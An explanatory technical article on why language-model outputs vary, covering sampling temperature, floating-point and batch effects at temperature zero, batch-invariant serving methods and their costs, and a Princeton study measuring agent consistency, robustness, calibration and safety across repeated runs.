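# Building reliable software around AI components whose outputs vary

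## What changes when a program relies on a component that can answer differently each time

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces more text, such as an answer, a summary, a label or a few lines of code. Most people meet such models as chatbots, but developers also place them inside other software, where no person reads the answer before the next line of code uses it. For example, an insurer's program might pass each incoming letter to a model, receive the word "claim" or "complaint", and file the letter accordingly. In *AI Software Should be More Like Plain Old Software*, Berger and Zorn (2024) use the term "AI software" for programs that call a language model while they run, and "plain old software" for programs that don't. They argue that AI software can do things that were out of reach before, but gives up guarantees that programmers had grown used to.

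Repeatability is the most basic of those guarantees. Ordinary code consists mostly of deterministic components, parts that always return the same output for the same input and state. In symbols:

s' = f(s, x)

Here s is the state of the program before a step, x is the input, and s' is the state afterwards. If a bank's code adds a deposit of 50 to a balance of 200, the new balance is 250, today and next year. A model call, meaning one request from a program to a language model and the answer it returns, has a different form:

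y ~ p(y | x)

The program receives y, a single draw from a probability distribution over all the answers the model could give to the input x. A component that draws its outputs from a distribution is stochastic. "Nondeterministic" is a broader term for any component that can give different outputs on repeated runs with the same visible input, whatever the cause. The word "visible" is needed because one could write the model as an ordinary function of x and the random numbers r used in a call, but the calling program never sees r.

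### How a model draws its answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For Claude, a token averages about three and a half English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends. Because each token depends on all the ones before it, one different pick near the start can change the rest of the answer.

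Temperature, written T, controls how random the pick is. As Pozo Ramos, in *temperature*, explains, the software divides every logit by T before it applies softmax, so a token with logit zᵢ has the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 the top token's probability rises to 0.87, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.51. The logits can't be divided by zero, so at T = 0 the software skips the random draw and always takes the most probable token, a rule called greedy decoding. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* describes greedy decoding as purely deterministic, which is true in theory, but Anthropic warns that identical requests can return different text even at temperature zero, for numerical reasons that the next section covers.

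Many developers can no longer lower the temperature. Google has deprecated the setting for Gemini 3.6 Flash and all later models. Its servers now ignore the value, and future models will return an error if a request includes it. Anthropic already returns an error for any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

### Four properties that people confuse

A developer who complains that a model "isn't deterministic" is often describing a different problem. For example, a program that asks a model to label customers' emails as refund requests or complaints can go wrong in four ways, any of which can occur without the others.

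An AI component may label the same email a refund request on one run and a complaint on the next. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a method for evaluating AI tools for software engineering, treats each output as a random variable that depends on the prompt, the model and its configuration. It separates quality (how well the system does on average) from stability (how much its performance varies across runs).

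The label may be wrong, whether or not it varies.

The answer may also depend on wording that should not matter. The message "I'd like my money back" might get a different label from "please reverse the charge", even if each gets the same label on every run. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites a multiple-choice test by Ding in which the accuracy of the most frequent answers fell from 0.50 to 0.29 when the answer options were reshuffled but the questions stayed the same. The size of the drop should be treated with some caution, because students on a graduate course ran the measurements without logging the exact model versions.

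Finally, there may be no complete specification of which label is right. For example, a customer might email to ask for a repair and, failing that, a refund, when nobody at the company has decided how to label such a request.

Removing variation from a model's output does not remove error. Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to the wrong label and 0.4 to the right one. Sampling at temperature 1 returns the right label two times in five. Greedy decoding makes the output repeatable, but it returns the wrong label every time.

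On some questions, real models repeat the same wrong answer across many samples. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) put science and trivia questions to nine open Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size). For each wrong greedy answer, they drew fifteen more answers at a temperature of 0.5, and they counted a self-consistent error if all fifteen meant the same as the wrong one. Errors that varied from sample to sample were much rarer in the larger models, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly with size. Those models are old by late-2026 standards, and the trend may not hold for current ones.

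Newer evidence supports this, with a complication. Althoubi used two Qwen3 models that can run with or without reasoning (intermediate working before the answer) on the same weights. In all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and both model sizes, turning reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. The median increase was 0.13. Reasoning also made the models wrong much less often, so a developer who turns it on should expect fewer errors but more repetition among those that remain.

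In medicine, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes, after adjusting for their scores on medical benchmarks. Within a single model, however, consistency on a given concept did not predict where the mistakes would fall, so a hospital could not use it to find the weak spots in its own model.

### What ordinary practice takes for granted

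Programmers rarely state the assumptions behind their working habits, because ordinary code mostly satisfies them. Each of the four properties breaks at least one.

| Assumption | What breaks it in a model call |
|---|---|
| A specification settles which outputs are correct | No complete specification |
| A unit test can compare the output with one expected value | Variation between runs, and several acceptable answers |
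| A bug reappears when someone repeats the input | Variation between runs |
| Behaviour changes only when the code changes | Sensitivity to rewording, and updates by the provider |
| Parts that work compose into a whole that works | Being wrong at some rate |

The law specifies what a function that computes sales tax must do. It fixes the rate and the rounding, and any output that departs from them is a bug. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for "summarise this letter well". A team can list requirements, such as a length limit and a ban on invented facts, but a summary can meet all of them and still mislead.

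Varying outputs make unit tests harder to write. A unit test runs a small piece of code on a known input and compares the output with the value the programmer expected. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) discusses why this is hard with agents, programs in which a language model chooses successive actions, such as tool calls, until a task ends. Correctness for agents is often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that one query can have many acceptable answers, and an answer that suits a technical lead may not suit a product manager. The test has to accept all of these answers and still catch real failures.

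Debugging also gets slower, because a programmer starts by trying to reproduce the bug. If a failure occurs in 2 percent of runs, it takes about 150 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it again. After the fix, it takes about as many runs without the failure before luck becomes an unlikely explanation for its absence.

A program's behaviour can change even when its code does not. Ortin points out that providers may alter a hosted model, or the systems that serve it, without changing its name or settings. Cohere, another provider, lets developers fix the seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, so that repeated requests return the same tokens, but it warns that its own updates may invalidate the seed. The team can also change the labels by tidying the wording of a prompt, which someone may think of as editing text rather than code.

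### How errors multiply along a chain

Composition matters most for long tasks. Programmers build large systems out of small ones because exact parts can stack in many layers without losing anything. A personal blog post, *Expert Systems are Still Hard*, argues that this pattern fails for machine learning, where each layer passes its errors to the next. The arithmetic is short. If a task has n steps and every one has to be right, then

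P(all n steps right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where pᵢ is the probability that step i is right given that all the earlier steps were. With the same p at every step this is pⁿ. A hundred steps at 99 percent each give 0.99 to the power 100, or about 0.37, so a component that sounds very reliable finishes the job without an error in little more than a third of runs. To finish 99 percent of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.99 percent of the time.

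The formula applies to a chain in which no errors are caught. If a check after each step detects nine errors in ten and never rejects a correct result, and a retry has an independent 99 percent chance of success, the probability that all hundred steps succeed rises from 0.37 to about 0.90. Reducing n, the number of steps the model performs, also raises this probability. In Stack Overflow's *Reliability for unreliable LLMs*, Jeu George, the chief executive of the software company Orkes, observes that some parts of an agent's work, such as sending an email or a notification, are fully deterministic. Ordinary code can do these steps, which removes all or nearly all of their effect on the product.

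### Unreliable parts before language models

A commenter who signs as potato (2025) argues that process engineers routinely plan for human error rates, and that software has had the unusual luxury of expecting determinism. *But LLMs are not deterministic!* argues that software never had that luxury, because threads run in an unpredictable order, caches hit or miss, memory clean-up starts at odd moments, and libraries change without warning. On this view, programmers already know how to build reliable systems from parts that behave unpredictably, and a language model is another such part.

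The argument is right about the general method, but several of its examples are weaker than they look. Memory clean-up and caching affect when something happens but normally don't change the result. Better comparisons are cases where the result itself can be wrong, and in those cases engineers usually know a good deal about the error. The Miller–Rabin test, a randomised algorithm for finding prime numbers, wrongly identifies a composite number as prime with a probability of at most one quarter per round. Each round makes a new random choice, so twenty rounds reduce that probability to below one in a trillion. Networks can corrupt data, but a checksum, a short number computed from the data, detects nearly all the damage. A thermometer's data sheet states its margin of error.

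A model call has no such bound on its error rate. A team can measure the rate on a sample of its own cases, but the result applies only to those cases and that version of the model, and the rate may change with a new kind of customer or a model update. Repeating the call also helps less than repeating Miller–Rabin, because if the model's most likely answer is wrong, it is still the most likely answer on each repeat.

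The errors are also hard to spot. A false answer reads as fluently as a true one, and Stack Overflow remarks that running a prompt ten times produces ten responses, all stated with equal confidence. Tan and colleagues measured how well automatic detectors find errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One detector samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on errors that did not. A detector trained on the model's internal activity did better on the repeated errors, scoring 0.79, compared with 0.92 on the varying ones.

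Human staff are the closest precedent, since a clerk's mistakes can also look plausible. But employers have long experience with the mistakes clerks make, and they use signatures, audits and second readers to catch them. Developers have only a few years of such experience with language models, and the models keep changing.

### Evans's example: which business domain does this code serve?

*AI Components for a Deterministic System (An Example)* (Evans, 2025) describes work with OpenEMR, an open-source medical records program. Evans, a software designer known for domain-driven design, wanted a model to identify which business domain each part of the code addresses. The answers were reasonable, but they took a different form each time. As a hypothetical example, one run might label a module "patient billing" and the next "healthcare finance". A person would probably treat these labels as equivalent,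 but a program that counts modules per domain would record two domains instead of one.

Evans attributes the problem to combining two tasks in one prompt: modelling, which means drawing up a set of categories, and classification, which means putting an item into an existing category. Modelling is hard and takes several attempts, while AI models classify far more repeatably. When a prompt asks for both, the categories change on every run, so a program can't compare or total the results. Evans therefore does the modelling once, freezes the list, and then asks the model to classify. For code that keeps arriving, Evans prompts the model to try the existing categories first and add a new one only if none fits.

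Evans tried using additional models to critique and judge candidate lists, but saw no improvement in this case. Repeated runs gave identical answers when the model instead used the North American Industry Classification System, a published standard for sorting businesses by industry. Evans recommends such standards for generic subjects. Where the categories help set a business apart, people should lead the modelling, according to *Eric Evans*, a developer's note on the article.

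The frozen list supplies part of the missing specification. It lets ordinary code reject any answer that is not on it, which is a simple exit check (a test, fixed in advance, that decides whether a model's result may take effect). This check cannot catch a wrong answer that is on the list. *Ingest*, a set of critical notes on the article, objects that Evans tried one codebase and checked whether the answers agreed with each other, not whether they were correct. The objection is fair, because a list so coarse that every module of a medical-records program fell under "health care" would produce perfect agreement, but the labels would not distinguish one module from another.

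## Identical requests at temperature zero that return different text

Identical requests at temperature zero can return different text, although in theory they should not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He on the blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test of this. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It received 80 different texts, and the most common one came back 78 times.

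All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's date of birth and ended at the word "in". Next, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split later into at least 72 versions.

### How other people's requests change the arithmetic

Computers do a model's arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Because the hardware rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times, summed it each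 time, and got 102 different totals.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. The order of addition depends on the kernel, a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU has many cores that work at the same time, and a fast kernel uses as many of them as it can. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two cores sum rows of four numbers. With one row, each core takes half of it, and the kernel computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four rows, each core takes whole rows and adds the numbers in each from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The total for a row can therefore depend on how many other rows there are.

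The number of rows depends on how many people are using the server. Handling requests one at a time would leave most of a GPU idle, so servers process many together in a batch, which grows and shrinks as requests arrive and finish. One can write the answer as

y = F(x, B)

where x is one user's request and B is the rest of the batch. No text passes from one request to another, and F is an ordinary function, so a server that received the same requests in the same batches would return the same answers. But a user controls only x and can't see B. From the user's side, the server gives different answers to the same question. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server running SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed.

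### Why the usual explanation fails

Thread timing does not normally explain why identical requests return different text, though many developers blame it. A GPU runs many threads at once, and they finish in an unpredictable order. Some kernels add up the threads' results in that order, using an operation called an atomic add. But the forward pass, the computation that turns a text into scores for the next token, normally contains no atomic adds, because engineers have found efficient ways to combine partial sums in a fixed order.

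Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. If thread timing affected the sums, some results should have differed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that whole models also gave identical bits on repeated runs when the hardware, software, number format and division of work among GPUs were fixed. Runs could differ only if a kernel used atomic operations, which kernels now rarely do.

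The correct diagnosis matters because engineers cannot control when threads finish, but they can write kernels whose result for one request does not depend on how many others share the batch. This property is called batch invariance.

### How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, but they can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows where two answers to the same question diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second.

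A lead of six points corresponds to a difference of only 0.125 between the two logits. The model was computing in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps two to three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, rounding one of them to the next value would erase the lead. More generally, as *MarginGate* (2026) notes, if rounding changes each logit by at most ε, the top token can change only where its logit exceeds the runner-up's by no more than about 2ε.

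Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again on a server handling several at once. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs diverged again almost immediately.

### How much the scores move

Reasoning models are especially prone to this variation because they write thousands of tokens before they answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of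 about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, which does not reason at length, the figures were 1.7 points and 211 tokens.

The nine-point difference in accuracy is smaller than it sounds, because the competition has only 30 problems and the difference amounts to fewer than three of them. On a set of 500 problems, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point. Results would also vary less on a single server than across different types of GPU.

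Yuan and colleagues partly blame thread timing, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their passage as an example of the mistaken explanation. The Yuan team's measurements don't depend on that explanation, since they changed the hardware and batch sizes deliberately. Their remedy is to keep more digits. In FP32, a 32-bit format, only 2.2 percent of the reasoning model's answers to the 500 problems diverged, against more than 90 percent in BF16. FP32 doubles the memory and running time, so they also propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each multiplication. LayerCast needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4 percent. Extra digits make rounding less likely to change which token the model picks, but they don't rule it out.

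Customers of a hosted model can't choose the number format or the hardware. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five hosted models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs. They also report a gap of up to 70 percent between two hypothetical runs, one that gets a question right if any of the ten runs did and one that gets it wrong if any of the ten did.

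The wording varied more than the answers. On a navigation task, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6 percent of the questions, but wrote identical text for only 46 percent. On college mathematics, it chose the same option every time for half of the questions and never wrote identical text. These models are now old, and Atil and colleagues could only guess at what happened inside the hosted services. But Llama 3 8B gave repeatable results when they ran it on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, which fits the later diagnosis.

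### Fixing the order of the additions

Three operations in a language model add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Thinking Machines Lab wrote a batch-invariant version of each.

Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent a token, which requires averaging their squares. The new kernel always assigns all the numbers for one token to one core. A small batch leaves some cores idle but still finishes quickly.

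Standard libraries switch between matrix multiplication methods depending on the size of the matrices. The company compiled a single method and used it for every size, which was about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

Attention, the step in which a new token draws on the earlier ones, is harder to make independent of server load. A model generates one token at a time, but each may draw on thousands of earlier tokens, so the kernel must divide them among several cores to run at a reasonable speed. The usual method divides them into however many equal pieces would keep the GPU busy. It might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and two pieces of 500 on a busy one, which groups the additions differently. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, 1,000 tokens always make three pieces of 256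 and one of 232, whatever the load.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. To measure how much the kernels slow generation, the company ran a separate test in which a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, wrote 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. vLLM, another widely used serving program, took 26 seconds with its standard kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel reduced the time to 42 seconds.

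### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Later in September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* announced a deterministic mode for SGLang based on the same kernels. In 50 trials with varying batches, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in a single test, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode also works above temperature zero, where each request can carry a seed and the same input and seed always give the same sample.

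If one request in a batch requires deterministic output, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels. Gond and colleagues measured an SGLang server that produced 845 tokens per second for ten requests and 931 for eleven. When the eleventh request required deterministic output, the rate fell to 415.

Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens with the fast kernels and then recomputes the recent ones in a batch of fixed size. If the results match, the server releases the tokens to the user. Otherwise, it returns to the last matching token, adds the recomputed token that follows, and continues from there. Only requests that need repeatable output go through this check, and in the same test the server produced 911 tokens per second. *MarginGate* describes a variant that runs the check only where the top two tokens are nearly tied.

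CoRun keeps most of the fast kernels and makes the batch size constant. Most standard kernels give a request the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. The server therefore processes each prompt separately, then generates tokens in batches of exactly 256, padding any empty places. This suits a server with a long queue, but Zhao and colleagues found that with only one active request, padding to more than 64 places made CoRun slower than batch-invariant kernels.

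Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are individually batch-invariant, and that the variation arises when the serving program chooses between them according to the batch. Detent fixes those choices in advance for each kind of workload.

| Method | Test | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode, by LMSYS | Qwen3-8B, 256 requests | 34% slower than normal mode on average |
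| LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, all requests deterministic | Faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads, 6% slower on the other |
| CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues | Three large models | 15–324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but usually fewer than normal mode |
| Detent, by Xin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B | 1.04–1.17 times the normal time per token, against 1.67–10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes |

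The tests differ too much to rank the methods by these numbers. For example, Zhao and colleagues tested LLM-42 on a heavily loaded server where every request needed repeatable output, and found it slower than both CoRun and vLLM's batch-invariant mode. LLM-42 also had to discard 18 percent of the tokens from Qwen3-8B and 45 percent from Qwen3-30B. Still, the slowdown has clearly shrunk since the first version, which took twice as long. DeepSeek now uses batch-invariant kernels to both train and serve a major model, with "minimal performance overhead" according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

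A server mode labelled "deterministic" may not cover everything the server does, such as reading a long prompt in several pieces or reusing stored work from an earlier request that began with the same words. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared logits bit by bit under such changes, using two configurations each of vLLM's and SGLang's modes for repeatable output. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons in every category. Many of these mismatches would leave the text unchanged, but a team that relies on exact repeatability should test it on its own model. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation still labels the mode as beta, and Gemma 3 is not on its list of verified models. Qin and colleagues also built a server with a machine-checked proof of repeatability. It passed all 5,488 comparisons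 on seven models, but it runs more slowly than the normal modes.

### Is repeatability worth having?

Thinking Machines Lab argues that it is defeatist for engineers to dismiss small differences in output just because the system is already probabilistic. These differences matter in practice mainly for debugging, audit and training.

Rare failures are slow to reproduce when outputs vary. If the model's output caused the failure and the developer logged the full request and its seed, a server with repeatable outputs can reproduce the failure in one run. An auditor can also rerun a logged request on such a server to check that the answer came from the model the provider named. Xin and colleagues point out that outsiders can't do this when the answer depends on who else was using the server.

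In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training program needs the probability of each token the model wrote, but it rounds differently from the program that serves the model, so it works from slightly wrong numbers. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's training runs with this mismatch, the model's reward collapsed partway through. A run in which both programs computed identical bits went smoothly, as did a run with a standard statistical correction for the mismatch, so repeatability is not the only remedy.

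In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against making bit-identical output the default, because a single repeatable answer hides the rest of the model's distribution. If a model gives dangerous instructions in 1 percent of samples, a safety test that checks one answer at temperature zero will probably miss them, whereas 300 samples have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. They report that single-answer tests underestimated both what models can do and how often they fail. They want servers to aim instead for a stable distribution of outputs and a stable meaning.

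This is a strong argument against judging a model by one greedy answer, but it is only a weak argument against batch-invariant kernels, because SGLang's seeds let a tester draw 1,000 different samples and still reproduce any one of them. The accidental variation at temperature zero is also a poor guide to the model's distribution. The model must have rated "Queens" and "New York City" almost equally likely for rounding to decide between them, yet 992 runs produced "Queens" and only 8 produced "New York City".

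Rounding can even distort the distribution that Joshi and colleagues want to measure. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical variation significantly affects token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and can change sampled text as well as greedy text. Rounding affects averages much less. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 64 sampled runs of their reasoning model on the competition problems, the standard deviation across set-ups was only 0.37 points.

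The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Joshi and colleagues accept that identical bits are extremely valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits, and LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. They still disagree about whether everyone should accept slower servers by default. The slowdown was a stronger objection when it was 60 percent than it is at the 4 to 17 percent that Detent achieved.

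*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) takes a third position, that a business process can behave predictably even if the model calls inside it do not. Evans's frozen list of categories is a simple example, because the program ignores differences in wording and keeps only the category. This looks like the better place to start for most products, especially where the team rents a model and doesn't control the server. It would not help a team that needs to reproduce a particular failure or train a model.

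### What repeatability leaves untouched

Qin and colleagues note that a server that returned the same meaningless token to every request would count as deterministic. A deterministic server can still give wrong answers, or give a different answer when a customer rewords a request.

Repeatability also depends on the system staying the same. CoRun's guarantee, for example, applies only when the model weights, hardware, software and division of work among GPUs are unchanged. If a provider updates the model, or introduces a fault while moving it to new machines, the answers can change even if the kernels always add numbers in the same order.

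An agent's input often changes between runs. If an agent runs the same web search on Monday and Tuesday, it may get different pages. Its next model call then starts from different text, so the two runs can end differently even if every model call is repeatable.

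## The same agent tasks run five times

An agent can complete a task once and fail at it the next time. Most published scores would not show this, because benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, usually run each task once and report the share that succeeded. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University ran each task five times. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that came out between March 2024 and May 2026.

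The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions with short factual answers, but finding them can take web searches, file handling and many steps of reasoning. In τ-bench ("tau-bench"), the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and succeeds only if it leaves the bookings database in exactly the right state. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

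They set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it. When one of those models succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next, the cause was either the numerical effects described in the previous section or a change outside the model, such as an updated web page.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They took these dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where a failure can kill people.

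Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of the same task give the same outcome, whether or not that outcome is correct. An airline agent that approves a refund in three runs and denies it in two is inconsistent, whatever the refund policy is. The consistency score also compares the actions and the cost of each run, because a company can't budget for an agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on the next.

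Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1, so an agent that falls from 80 to 60 percent scores 0.75. The team changed the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o paraphrase each task five times in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They renamed data fields and reformatted dates and times. They also injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, with a probability of 0.2 per call.

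Predictability concerns whether an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the team asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. A calibrated agent succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks where it reports 80 percent confidence. But an agent that reports 70 percent on every task and succeeds on 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence scores don't help users choose which answers to check. So the study also measures discrimination, which is how often a success gets a higher confidence score than a failure.

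Safety has a narrow meaning here: how often an agent breaks a rule, such as charging the wrong amount, and how much harm results. The score is

1 − P(violation) × (average severity of a violation)

where severity runs from 0.25 to 1 and GPT-4o acts as the judge. An agent that behaved well 99 percent of the time and did the greatest possible harm in the remaining 1 percent would score 0.99. For this reason, the overall reliability score averages the other three dimensions and leaves safety out.

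### Scoring repeated runs

The part of consistency that concerns success and failure, called outcome consistency, has a short formula:

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent solved task t. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. With p = 0.9, the score is 0.8 squared, or 0.64, and two runs have an 18 percent chance of ending differently. In general, this chance is (1 − C)/2.

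Two other measures are common. The probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed is pass^k. If the runs of a task are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds (pass@5) is 0.99999, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.59. A programmer who can retry up to five times until the code passes its tests will almost always get a working result. But if an airline uses the agent to handle five identical refund requests with nobody checking, the agent will get at least one wrong about 41% of the time.

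You cannot tell from the average success rate which of these measures will be high. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80 percent of runs. One always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100, and the other solves each task 80 percent of the time.

| | Always solves the same 80 tasks | Solves each task 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
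| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

A team using the consistent agent can find the 20 tasks that it fails and give them to people. The inconsistent agent has no such fixed list of failures, but retries will fix nearly all of them if there is a way to tell when a run has succeeded.

According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an error in the study's preprint gave a score of 0 to any task whose runs did not all agree. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper* reported outcome consistency of 30 to 75 percent, but because of the error, this range was in effect the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. The corrected formula is better, but with five runs it still somewhat overstates an agent's consistency. An agent that solved every task with probability one half would score about 0.2 on average, because chance alone often produces four or five matching outcomes.

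### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over the 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where Princeton researchers found two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, no more reliable than their predecessors.

How small the reliability gains look depends partly on how they are measured. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, averaged 17 percent accuracy across the two benchmarks and scored 0.69 for reliability. The top-ranked agent had 75 percent accuracy and scored 0.87. Its failure rate was 70 percent lower than Haiku's, and the gap between its reliability score and a perfect 1 was 58 percent smaller, so by this measure reliability improved only slightly less than accuracy.

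The overall score also has little room to rise, because most models already score close to 1 for handling faults and changed formats. The fault test may be too easy, because in the study's pseudocode the test program itself retries a failed call up to three times. The chance of recovery is 30 percent on the first retry, 50 percent on the second and 70 percent on the third. With 20 percent of calls failing initially, the agent receives an error on only about 2 percent of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

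Paraphrasing the instructions hurt performance more. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the agent with the highest overall reliability kept 77 percent of its accuracy when the instructions were worded casually, and the lowest-ranked agent kept 66 percent. But most of the newest models lost little on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request allows only a few sensible sequences of actions, however the customer phrases it, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to a completely different web search.

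Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated or got worse. Even on τ-bench, for most agents, setting aside the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random. An average confidence that matches the average success rate is of little use to an airline that wants to send the doubtful cases to its staff.

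Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more in what they try. The formula offers a simpler explanation for some of this. An agent that fails nearly everything is bound to be consistent, because outcome consistency is at least (2A − 1)², where A is average accuracy. On τ-bench, for example, Claude 3 Haiku solved only 20.5 percent of tasks but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page.

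The same effect appears across many models on GAIA. The four agents with accuracy above 68 percent scored 0.83 or 0.84 for outcome consistency. Claude 3 Haiku, with 12.9 percent accuracy, also scored 0.84. The eight agents with accuracy between 30 and 63 percent scored from 0.58 to 0.76. The comparison of small and large models would be fairer if it were limited to models with similar accuracy.

Inconsistency matters more for GPT-5.5, because it succeeds often enough for people to rely on it. It answered 62.8 percent of GAIA questions correctly, with an outcome consistency of 0.60. After an adjustment for the small number of runs, this means two attempts at the same question ended differently about a quarter of the time. The model was much steadier on airline tasks, where Princeton's *Agent* page for it gives an overall consistency of 0.84, compared with 0.61 on GAIA.

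These results have several limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. They used two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions) for each. A language model judged the safety violations, and other researchers could reasonably have chosen different metrics or weights. With only 26 airline tasks, one task succeeding four times instead of five lowers outcome consistency by about 0.025, so small differences between models mean little.

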